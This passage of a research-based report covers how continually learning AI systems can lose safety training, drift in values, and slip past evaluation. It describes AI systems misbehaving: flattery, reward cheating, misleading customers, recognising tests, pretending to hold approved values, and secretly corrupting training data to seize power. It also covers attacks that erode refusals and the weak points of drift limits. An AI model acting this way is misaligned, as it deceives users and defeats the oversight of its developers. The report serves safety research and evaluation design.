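|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples as a tenth of the data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad, an earlier protection method | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With plain fine-tuning, each of the first three subjects lowered Llama's score by more than the one before, and the losses slowed only once the score was already low. The score of a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the first three subjects. Methods designed to reduce ordinary forgetting helped only a little. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, Llama's score after three subjects was 52.1.

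SafeAnchor protects certain combinations of weights instead. Guo and colleagues use 500 examples of good responses, including refusals, to find the few directions in which a change to the weights would most alter such responses. During training on a new subject, they remove the part of each gradient *g* that lies in those directions:

*g*′ = *g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*

The columns of *V* are the protected directions. The two-weight network shows why this method can work better than EWC. Any weights that add up to 2 solve task A, so only the direction (1, 1) needs protection. The gradient for task B is proportional to (1, 0), and removing its part along (1, 1) leaves (½, −½). Training on B then lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, so the network moves from (1, 1) to (0, 2), the solution to both tasks that EWC couldn't reach.

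The full method relaxes this rule in layers where it would block too much learning. It also penalises changes in the model's responses to the safety examples. After each subject, it checks how often the model refuses and retrains it briefly if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. The protected model scored 61.4 on the three subjects, slightly below the 62.7 scored after plain fine-tuning.

These results suggest that developers can prevent most of the erosion, but SafeAnchor only slowed it. At a loss of about two points per subject, the score would halve after 23 subjects, and Guo and colleagues note that a long sequence could use up the unprotected directions. They tested only models with about 7 billion weights and cite work suggesting that larger models revert more strongly to their behaviour from before safety training.

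The damage also varies between studies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by only 6.5% in models that use all their weights for every token. Guo and colleagues trained on supplied answers, so their experiments don't test whether reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts would spare refusals. It might, because it often does less damage to a model's other abilities.

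### Jobs can reward the wrong behaviour

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, the system learns from whatever its job rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, compares this with people at work. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. People rewarded for engagement may drift towards content that grabs attention without being true or useful. The comparison makes the risk plausible but doesn't measure it in AI systems.

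The invoicing assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it earns a reward whenever a customer pays within a week, and customers pay faster after a message that hints at legal action the firm doesn't intend to take. Each quick payment then makes the assistant more likely to send another misleading message, even though nobody told it to mislead anyone. ChatGPT's GPT-4o model learned to flatter users from a similar reward, their approval.

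Subramani and colleagues also point to an experiment with questionable incentives. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights while people use it. A judge model reads the user's next message and scores the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a correction, the judge turns it into a hint, which the system uses for self-distillation.

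Wang and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion weights on maths homework from a simulated student who wanted answers that didn't look AI-written. The student asked for a revision whenever an answer contained signs of AI writing, such as bold text or a numbered list. The researchers counted the sessions until the model's first answer satisfied the student three times in a row without a reminder. This took 19.2 sessions on average when the model learned from the student alone, and 11.6 when it also learned from a simulated teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a simulated teacher who wanted friendly comments. In the second case, the same model was helping the student hide the use of AI and helping the staff assess the homework.

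This shows that a deployed model can quickly learn a questionable preference. The test measured only how fast the model adapted, not whether it became more deceptive in other work. The agent also learned the student's preference without weight updates, in about 13 sessions, when it used memories stored by Mem0.

### When a narrow lesson affects other behaviour

If a system learned something harmful in one job, it would be more worrying if that also changed its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, then asked it about unrelated subjects. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a goal of taking over the world, although the training data contained nothing like this. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the erosion of refusals,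 in which a model becomes more likely to comply with harmful requests but doesn't necessarily develop harmful tendencies of its own.

The first figures may have overstated how common the effect was. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the 48 questions Betley's team had chosen in advance.

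Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so they could subtract any damage from fine-tuning itself. They had the open models complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a killing after training on insecure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights.

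The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, when tests still showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, a developer could have stopped training before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by not training for too long.

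That advice is hard to apply to continual learning. A developer can end a fine-tuning run when the model has learned the task, but an assistant that updates its weights every day keeps training on tasks it has already learned. It would need a rule for when to stop training on familiar work. The effect was most consistent in very large models, so its absence from most of the smaller ones is weak evidence that frontier systems would avoid it.

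Other studies that Schreiber and Goldstein review found the same effect after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. They also review a study in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on their rewards, without any harmful content in the data. Cursor's programming agent, Composer, learned to cheat on its reward in live use, though nothing in Cursor's account suggests that its behaviour changed more widely. Another study found misalignment in 2–17% of answers when models read bad medical or security advice in their context windows, without being trained on it.

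Researchers disagree about why this happens. One theory is that harmful examples push a model along a single internal direction that separates good behaviour from bad in every subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no such direction that carried over from one misaligned model to another. They found that questions tended to get more harmful answers the closer they lay to the training data in the original model's internal states (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that internal states from before the fine-tuning helped predict which answers would be misaligned.

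If this holds for learning on the job, an assistant that learns to mislead customers about late payments is more likely to start misleading them about prices than to turn against its developer. The developer might also be able to estimate the side effects of an update before making it. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as an open question.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

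The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, but as mentions of goblins became more common there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without that setting. OpenAI also found many mentions in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, since developers reuse some of a model's answers as training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered its training data and instructed its coding agent to avoid the habit.

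These models changed through separate releases, and OpenAI still took months to find the cause. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to notice and count. A slightly greater willingness to mislead users could spread in the same way, but there would be no particular word to search for.

### Agents that rethink their goals

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent could come to treat several separate values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, a goal that accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special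 case of general relativity.

Ngo describes a trade-off between making values simpler and preserving existing ones, which he calls conservatism. The resulting values can be good or bad. An AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into doing what people would have wanted in an ideal setting. One that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value influence over people in general.

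Suppose the invoicing assistant has learned to obey the clerk, be honest with customers and get invoices paid. One day the clerk asks it to tell a customer that a payment is due earlier than it is. The assistant can't both obey the clerk and be honest, and it might conclude that all its values were really about serving the firm. That conclusion would fit nearly everything it had done before, but it would also give the assistant a reason to ignore the clerk whenever it thought it knew better what the firm needed.

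*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several triggers for such reflection, including conflicts between goals. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its core values and endorse them. An agent may also meet new situations in which human preferences are unclear, and have to reason about what people would want. Or its view of the world may change. For example, it might value conscious welfare and then decide that consciousness doesn't exist.

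A system that saves the conclusions it reaches through reflection, in notes or weights, can act on them for months and build on them. Memory therefore gives reflection a much larger effect, whether or not the system reflects more often.

However, an agent may have no reason to question its highest goals. It can work out how to get an invoice paid without asking whether firms ought to be paid, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will already be in the habit of questioning goals. They concede that it's less obvious whether this habit would extend to its highest goals, and that several other researchers disagree with them. An agent could also leave a conflict between its values unresolved and follow whichever seemed stronger each time, as people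 often do.

Ngo himself cautions that moral philosophy may be a misleading guide to what AI systems will do, because people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but almost none to systematise their taste in food. He also expects early advanced AI systems to be more conservative about their values than people are.

Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that values resources in general might end up valuing only money if it trains on tasks where money is the only resource. Similarly, an invoicing assistant that spends years in one job might come to value prompt payment without ever forming a broader goal. Ngo's post and the one by Subramani and colleagues are arguments, and neither reports an experiment that shows which tendency would be stronger.

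### Values that spread between copies

The deployment argument depends on copies sharing what they learn, and values could spread through the same channels. Alex Mallen describes this concern in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from one mind to another.

Mallen argues that some values give a copy a reason to spread them. A copy that wants a particular long-term outcome can make it more likely by getting later copies to want it too, and a shared memory gives it a way to do so. A copy that cares only about finishing today's invoice gains nothing by influencing others. Values that motivate copies to spread them could start out rare and become common, and Mallen thinks many of them would be dangerous.

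In his example, an AI occasionally notices that it dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it leaves a prominent note for later copies in a memory that people can't read. Over time, the concern might become strong enough to motivate copies to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data of future models.

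Whether such a value spreads depends on how many new holders each existing one creates. In a simple illustration, suppose every copy with the value leads to *R* copies with it in the next round of work. If *n*₀ copies have it at first, the number after *t* rounds is

*n*ₜ = *n*₀*R*^*t*

With *R* = 2, a single copy would become about a million in 20 rounds. With *R* = 0.9, a thousand copies would shrink to about one after 65 rounds. Mallen's post contains no measurements that could be used to estimate *R*.

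*R* could exceed 1 only if developers let copies write to a memory that lasts across many tasks and some copies already had such values. Those copies' notes would also have to change what later copies want, not only what they know, without the developer noticing. Mallen described the risk as "currently speculative" because he knew of no clear examples and couldn't say what kind of memory would carry the values.

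Some evidence supports parts of the process. Subramani and colleagues mention AI personas that persuaded users to start them in new chats and to post text online that helped others do the same. This suggests that text can reproduce a persona, although people did the copying in these cases. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which misalignment passed from one model to another through distillation. When developers use distillation to combine specialist models, a specialist with bad values might pass on those values along with its skills.

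A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubted that deployment would create dangerous values if training hadn't, because reinforcement learning selects behaviour more intensively than copies of a model are likely to select notes. Selecting for long-term aims would also be slow, since judging notes by the results of six-month projects would allow few rounds. The commenter therefore expected careless work or cheating to spread first, because models already show these faults in training. The commenter also thought it would be very hard to find any text that caused a current model with fixed weights to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes.

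Mallen answered that an agent has more reason to think about the future when it is working than when it is being trained. Almost nothing it does in a training exercise has lasting effects. A work project continues after the next weight update, so an agent that cares about the project may try to keep that update from changing its approach. It could do this by pretending to have the values its developer wants.

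The commenter accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment but still thought scheming through text memories was unlikely. The objection is persuasive when the memories are readable notes and the weights are fixed, but weaker when people can't read the memories, a case the commenter was reluctant to make predictions about.

One disadvantage of text is that an agent could copy a few files that define its personality much more easily than it could copy a model's weights. If those files contained everything it had learned, the agent could start new agents with the same values somewhere else.

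### Deliberate steering

Some people will try to change a system's values on purpose, as some did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish this deliberate steering from unintended drift, though both can lead to the same behaviour. In one of their examples of drift, a coding system helps a security researcher with legitimate work and becomes skilled at exploiting software flaws as a side effect. In deliberate steering, an attacker selects the experiences the system learns from, each of which may look harmless.

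Subramani and colleagues think this would be harder to detect than misuse of today's fine-tuning services, where a developer can check a customer's entire dataset before training begins. They add that leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data would offer less protection, because the model could learn it after release.

How far the damage spreads depends on how the system shares its lessons. If each user has separate notes or weights, an attacker changes only one copy, though that may be enough for someone who wants help with a harmful project. If all users share one model, an attack could affect everyone. The attacker's lessons would be a tiny share of the total but could still do harm. Guo and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples undid the effect of 100,000 safety examples.

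Protection against accidental erosion also seems to help against deliberate attacks. When Guo and colleagues attacked models they had trained on three subjects, the model trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with plain fine-tuning. They used a weaker form of the attack to save computation, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

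### How learning could help

Continual learning could also make a system's values easier to inspect and correct. If an assistant writes its lessons in plain text, its developer can read them, find the one about hinting at legal action and delete it. These notes show what the system retained, which is more informative than a record of everything it saw. An agent that remembers its past work could also explain its decisions better, if it was honest. However, Redwood Research warns that a note could convey a bad lesson in innocent-looking words, and a readable memory doesn't show what a system has learned in its weights.

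A system that learns quickly might also lose a bad habit quickly. OpenAI couldn't remove the cause of GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins before training the model, because it hadn't found the cause yet. With live updates, OpenAI could have started correcting the habit as soon as it found the cause. But fast updates could also have spread the habit sooner, and a method that teaches new skills efficiently may not work as well for values.

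Developers could also keep repeating a model's character training, which gives an assistant its personality and values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount every day before the updated model returns to users, in a cycle like the one Cursor uses for Composer. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this would help but might not be enough. When they made safety examples a tenth of the training data, the safety score after three subjects was 64.8, compared with 43.6 without those examples and 91.4 originally. Their longest test had five rounds of training, while an assistant that learned every day would go through hundreds a year.

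## How can a system be tested if it changes after release?

Repeating a model's safety training every day helps only if the developer can tell whether it worked. Developers and outside evaluators mostly test a model before release and assume that users will get the model they tested. That assumption holds for a frozen model, but if the model keeps learning, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

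### Why a passed test expires

Suppose evaluators test CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described in January 2026. CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It passes and goes into service, where it keeps learning from its users. Over the next six months, the results could stop being true in three ways:

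1. CodeBot gains abilities, such as exploiting the software flaws that security researchers discuss with it.
2. Its refusals weaken. Users often object to a refusal by explaining that they are testing their own company's security, and many are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people.
3. It learns to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, and CodeBot becomes more careful with those than with ordinary work.

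A second round of tests would reveal the new abilities and the weaker refusals, unless CodeBot had also learned to recognise tests.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in real agents whose weights never changed. The agents saved notes on harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and the researchers then gave them harmful requests. On one web test, GPT-4o carried out 51% of these requests with its notes, up from 37% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the figures were 38% and 17%, so the content of the notes caused the change. In the household, the researchers repeated the safety test every 20 steps. All seven models got worse early on, and none returned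 to its starting level.

A system that changes after release could be tested repeatedly, but Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she updated in 2026, that present evaluations cost too much to run continually. She imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute. Together, those models would go through about 263 million versions a year. If a full evaluation cost $1,000, an invented figure, testing every version would cost about $263 billion.

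Repeating a test can also make it less reliable. Chan warns that a model may adapt to evaluations it is given repeatedly, especially if the results feed into what it learns from. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off. But if the developer keeps only the updates that pass the tests, the model's test results may still improve more than its behavior does.

Safety training also loses the advantage of being the last change made to a model, because the model keeps learning from its work after release. This learning may weaken methods for containing models that their developers don't trust.

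For the same reason, excluding dangerous knowledge, such as material on biological weapons, from a model's pretraining data is less effective if the model keeps learning after release. The model could build up the missing knowledge over months, whereas a frozen model can take in and connect only a limited amount of such material in its context window.

### Forecasting where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system changes as it learns. They agree that testing it after every update would be ideal, but consider this infeasible when each user's copy changes often and in its own way.

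One approach is to start by describing the system at each moment with a behavioural profile, which covers what it can do and what it tends to do. A profile is much simpler than a list of billions of weights. Psychologists make a similar simplification when they describe a person by traits instead of by genes and life history.

Evaluators would then map the profiles a system can reach. They would run many copies in a sandbox, a controlled imitation of the real world, and let them learn over many sessions. Some copies would follow scripts, a few of them written by people trying to corrupt the system. Others would work for simulated users who react to what the system does, or would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, evaluators would switch off each copy's learning, run ordinary tests on it, record its profile and switch learning back on. The map would show how often ordinary use leads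 to harmful behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

When a system can choose its tasks, it is important to record its choices. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot might avoid situations in which it is likely to fail. A fixed test could then give it a misleadingly high score.

The sandbox records would also serve as training data for a predictive monitor, a program that learns the relation

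(state now, coming experiences) → profile afterwards

After release, the monitor would track each copy. For the invoicing assistant, it might estimate a 15% chance that another month of dealing with late-paying customers would lead the assistant to send misleading threats. The developer could then pause the assistant's learning before any customer received one. A good monitor would also report the uncertainty in its estimates and warn the developer when a copy became harder to predict.

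In this scheme, the map is the main defence against accidental harm because it shows how normal use changes the system. The first sign of an attack may be a strange sequence of experiences, so forecasting is the main defence against attackers.

Researchers have built parts of this. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a session. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues built a simulated trading sandbox for agents that learn by saving memories or skill files. Each agent had five chances to update, and the researchers tested a read-only copy of it before the first chance and after every chance.

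The results show why average scores aren't enough. Agents using a method called SkillOpt got worse at an earlier skill in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for agents that saved nothing. But in the worst tenth of cases, the SkillOpt agents lost an average of 12.7 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 for the agents that saved nothing. The benchmark measured trading skill, not safety, and it covered only five updates, which is very few compared with months of work.

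### Why forecasts might fail

A monitor can learn from the sandbox only if similar systems with similar experiences develop in similar ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that this may not hold. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δₜ = δ₀e^(λ*t*)

where λ is positive. Suppose a difference between two copies doubles every session, and forecasts become useless once an initial error has grown a thousandfold. The monitor can then see about 10 sessions ahead. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 3.3 sessions. Weather forecasting has the same problem, although scientists know the equations well.

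A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into once it comes close to them. Suppose one invoicing assistant happens to save a note that stern reminders work. It retrieves the note, sends more stern reminders, and records those that succeed. Another copy starts with polite reminders and settles on politeness in the same way. Testers would miss the stern pattern if every copy in their sandbox started out polite.

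Rare paths are hard to find even in a realistic sandbox. If one path in 10,000 leads to harmful behaviour, 300 independent runs have a 97% chance of missing it, yet about 100 of a million deployed copies would follow it. Repeated runs can reveal a harmful path but cannot prove that none exists. Attackers increase the risk because they can search for experiences that no ordinary user would provide.

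Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design systems that avoid these problems. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience:

|*z*′ − *w*′| ≤ *c*|*z* − *w*|, with *c* < 1

Here *z* and *w* are the copies' states before the update, and *z*′ and *w*′ are their states after it. With *c* = 0.9, at most 0.5% of the original difference remains after 50 updates. That makes the system predictable, but the difference might be a useful lesson that only one copy had learned, so a system that contracted in every respect would be predictable partly because it forgot such lessons.

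Some researchers accept that general-purpose learners may be unable to avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They say that only experiments can settle the question, so evaluators should start with today's systems, which already learn in context and through stored memory. This is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't yet give developers a way to certify anything.

They also argue that existing methods are not enough. Filters on a model's outputs can catch plainly harmful text, but may miss new abilities or detect them too late. Developers tune monitors to the released version, so the monitors may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to handle properly. Researchers could test every skill of older learning systems after each lesson, but only because those systems had a few well-defined tasks. Evaluators now explore a range of possible behaviours by attacking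 a model or fine-tuning it before release, but those tests don't use information about what a particular copy is encountering.

Some people object that thorough testing is already impossible because users build new kinds of agents around released models. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that those agents learn too, so testing the paths their learning could take would be part of the solution.

### Updates that must pass a test

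A developer can hold back an update until it passes a test, even without a forecast, as Cursor does before it releases a new version of Composer. Lin, Liu and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a rule. Their agents proposed new versions of a skill file, and the researchers compared a permissive rule for saving them with a stricter one that required improvement and checked for losses. They then tested every version on tasks that hadn't been used to decide whether to save it.

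| Result on unseen tasks | Permissive rule (%) | Strict rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Better versions missed | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 69.0 | 47.2 |
| Agreement between the acceptance test and unseen tasks | 56.9 | 55.8 |

"Harmful" here means that an update made the agent worse at trading. The strict rule halved the number of harmful updates accepted, mainly by accepting far fewer updates overall, since it was no better at predicting which ones would help. Even so, the agents performed better on average on unseen tasks under the strict rule, so accepting fewer updates was worthwhile in this case.

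Safety is harder to test this way because a dangerous fault may appear only in rare situations. A test also can't detect a fault it doesn't measure, as OpenAI discovered when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Batches delay useful lessons as well. If the invoicing assistant's weights change only once a month, the clerk's correction may wait weeks. The developer can reduce the effect of this delay by keeping the correction in a note until the next batch. It could also use a version that keeps learning within the company and give customers fully tested, frozen snapshots of it.

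### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it moves too far. A tight limit stops the model from learning much, but a loose one may never trigger a new test.

The distance between a system's old and new outputs is also a poor measure of danger. When the invoicing assistant learned to give the hospital 60 days, the KL divergence between its old and new outputs on such invoices was 0.92. If these invoices are 1% of its work, the average divergence over all its work is about 0.009. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the assistant's chance of refusing it falls from 98% to 2%. The divergence on that request is 3.7, but the average over all requests is only 0.0004. Any limit on the average that allowed the assistant to learn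 the hospital's terms would also allow it to stop refusing almost all harmful requests.

Developers can avoid this by measuring safety separately. SafeAnchor, the protection method described earlier, checked refusals after each subject and briefly retrained the model if they had fallen by more than 5%. The model's safety score still fell by about ten points over five subjects, and the model learned slightly less than an unprotected one. So a narrow limit has worked fairly well on small models, but it hasn't stopped drift completely.

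### Undoing a bad lesson

If a fault gets through testing, a developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this also removes anything useful the system has learned since that version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that would automatically pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that a system is becoming unpredictable. These would limit the harm but interrupt useful learning whenever the monitor gave a false alarm.

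Removing only the bad lesson would discard less of what the system has learned, but it is much harder. Suppose the invoicing assistant saves a note that hinting at legal action gets invoices paid. It later turns the note into a general rule, writes the rule into a skill file and shares the file with other copies of itself. Deleting the original note would leave the general rule and every copy of the skill file in place.

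In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair such descendants and few tests of whether a system stays safe once it resumes learning. Showing that a repair works is harder than showing that an attack works, because an attack only has to succeed once, while a repair has to hold wherever the lesson might reappear.

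Logs of what a system learned, and from whom, would help a developer trace these descendants. But detailed logs take up storage and may contain confidential records, such as the clerk's invoices. For weight updates, a log can list the training examples and still not show what the model learned from them. Chen and colleagues also point out that harmless information can become unsafe when a system reuses it more widely. For example, "Pay this supplier today" may be a proper instruction on Monday but a costly mistake if the system treats it as a standing rule. A useful log would therefore record each lesson and where it applies.

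Readable memory is easier to inspect and delete, but it leaves out skills that are hard to put into words. Zhao and colleagues also found that inspecting notes individually can miss a safety problem. Every note in their main experiments came from a harmless task, so someone reading them one by one would have found nothing to delete. From the notes as a whole, however, the agents learned to get tasks done but not when to refuse, and agents that retrieved more notes behaved less safely. Adding notes about refused requests reduced the harm but made the agents refuse some harmless requests too.

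### Keeping safety separate from learning

A developer could try to keep safety in fixed components and let only the others learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes this, but notes that current models hold skills and safety training in the same weights. Chan asks whether methods such as replay and elastic weight consolidation could protect a model's core values while letting its other beliefs change. Fixing those values would also preserve any mistakes in them.

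It's easier to put the safety components outside the model. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, froze the model that did the work, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and surrounded it with written safety rules, notes and permissions. A smaller model, the guard, judged whether its actions were safe. They ran 1,024 tasks, many of which included attacks, and compared safety components that stayed fixed with ones that learned:

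| System | Unsafe outcomes (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Working model alone | 74.7 | 22.7 |
| With a fixed guard | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| With fixed rules and a fixed guard | 28.4 | 43.8 |
| With rules that learn and a fixed guard | 18.0 | 75.2 |
| With rules and a guard that both learn | 14.0 | 76.1 |

A fixed guard prevented most of the unsafe outcomes, which supports the case for relying on filters. Letting the safety components learn halved the unsafe outcomes that remained and made the system more useful. To limit the guard's own drift, Cheng and colleagues penalised it for diverging from its original version.

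However, the system received the benchmark's assessment after each task, while people in a real office may never find out that an outcome was unsafe. The working model also stayed frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether outside safety components would remain effective if the model were learning too. Safety components that learn also need testing over time.

### Cheaper checks and a look inside

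The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares present evaluations to a driving test for a car that rebuilds itself afterwards. It suggests checking the model's internal mechanisms, as one might check that the car's brakes are still connected. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those after every batch of updates instead of testing a wide range of prompts. They might also notice damage to these features before the model's behaviour changed.

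Such checks would barely reduce the system's usefulness because they don't restrict learning. But researchers have mostly developed these methods on fixed models and lack mature ways to follow a feature as the weights change. A refusal mechanism might move to another part of the network and set off a false alarm, or it might stay intact while another change stopped it from working, which the check could miss.

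Chan lists two other checks that might take few enough resources to repeat. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and they can perform about as well as classifiers built from language models with a fraction of the computation. Invariance tests change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws both day and night, even after the laws change. An invoicing assistant should give two hospitals under the same rule the same payment terms, whatever the rule is that year. As of her talk, researchers had not applied either check to continually learning systems, and she doubted that the two checks would be enough.

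### The case for gradual release

All of these methods rely on people anticipating what might go wrong. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel argued that engineers rarely make anything safe mainly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He also thought gradual access would give society time to prepare, since nobody knows how people will use a very powerful AI.

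Sutskever partly accepted this. His company, SSI, had planned to build a superintelligence without releasing weaker products first, which would shield it from market pressure. He said even this plan would include a gradual release, and he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". His main reason was different from Patel's. He thinks people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that seeing it would make companies and governments take safety more seriously.

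Simple arithmetic supports Patel's point about rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, a laboratory that runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. In a product with a million sessions a day, the fault would occur about ten times on the first day. Developers would still need to hear about it, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend reporting channels like those that track the side effects of medicines.

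But an aeroplane's design stays the same between flights, so investigators can examine a crash, find the fault and correct it in every plane of that design. If a million copies of an assistant each learned separately, a fault in one might not exist in the others, and the same correction might not work for all of them. Even with one shared model, a fault reported on Monday might be in a version that had been replaced by Tuesday. Gradual release therefore works better for systems that change slowly enough for people to trace a failure to its cause.

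It also works best for faults that people notice and can survive. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery at first, so their ratings were a poor guide to the problem. A fault that helped someone build a biological weapon might do irreparable harm the first time it appeared. For dangers like this, a developer needs evidence before release, and a small trial with limited permissions is safer than giving every user a system that is still learning.

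## What does the law require of systems that change after release?

Most AI laws tie duties to an event, such as putting a product on the market. A system that learns continually may have no such event after its initial release. Suppose a developer collects users' corrections and ratings every day, trains one central model on them overnight and serves the new weights in the morning. Software tests each version, but no person decides whether to release it. Clerks use the model to draft invoices, recruiters use it to rank job applicants, and hospitals use a version that reads scans. The legal duties differ greatly between these uses, even though the training is the same.

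### High-risk systems in Europe

As part of its definition of an AI system, the European Union's AI Act says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text). The word "may" means that the definition covers both systems that keep learning after release and those that don't.

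The Act's heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment (such as those that rank job applicants), education and law enforcement, as well as many medical devices. The provider of a recruitment tool must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight, and must carry out a new one after a "substantial modification". A change after release counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the tool's intended purpose.

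According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation. The explanatory text on the Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time.

Whether a nightly update is legal without a new assessment therefore depends on what the provider wrote in its plan before the first sale. A plan that sets limits is better than one that says only "The tool will learn from recruiters", which gives nobody anything to assess. Suppose the plan allows a gap of up to two percentage points between the rates at which the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women, and the gap starts at zero. If it grows by 0.05 points a night, no single update looks important, but the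 tool reaches the limit after 40 nights. The provider would have to check each version against the limits in the assessment, because a comparison with the previous night's version would never show more than a 0.05-point change.

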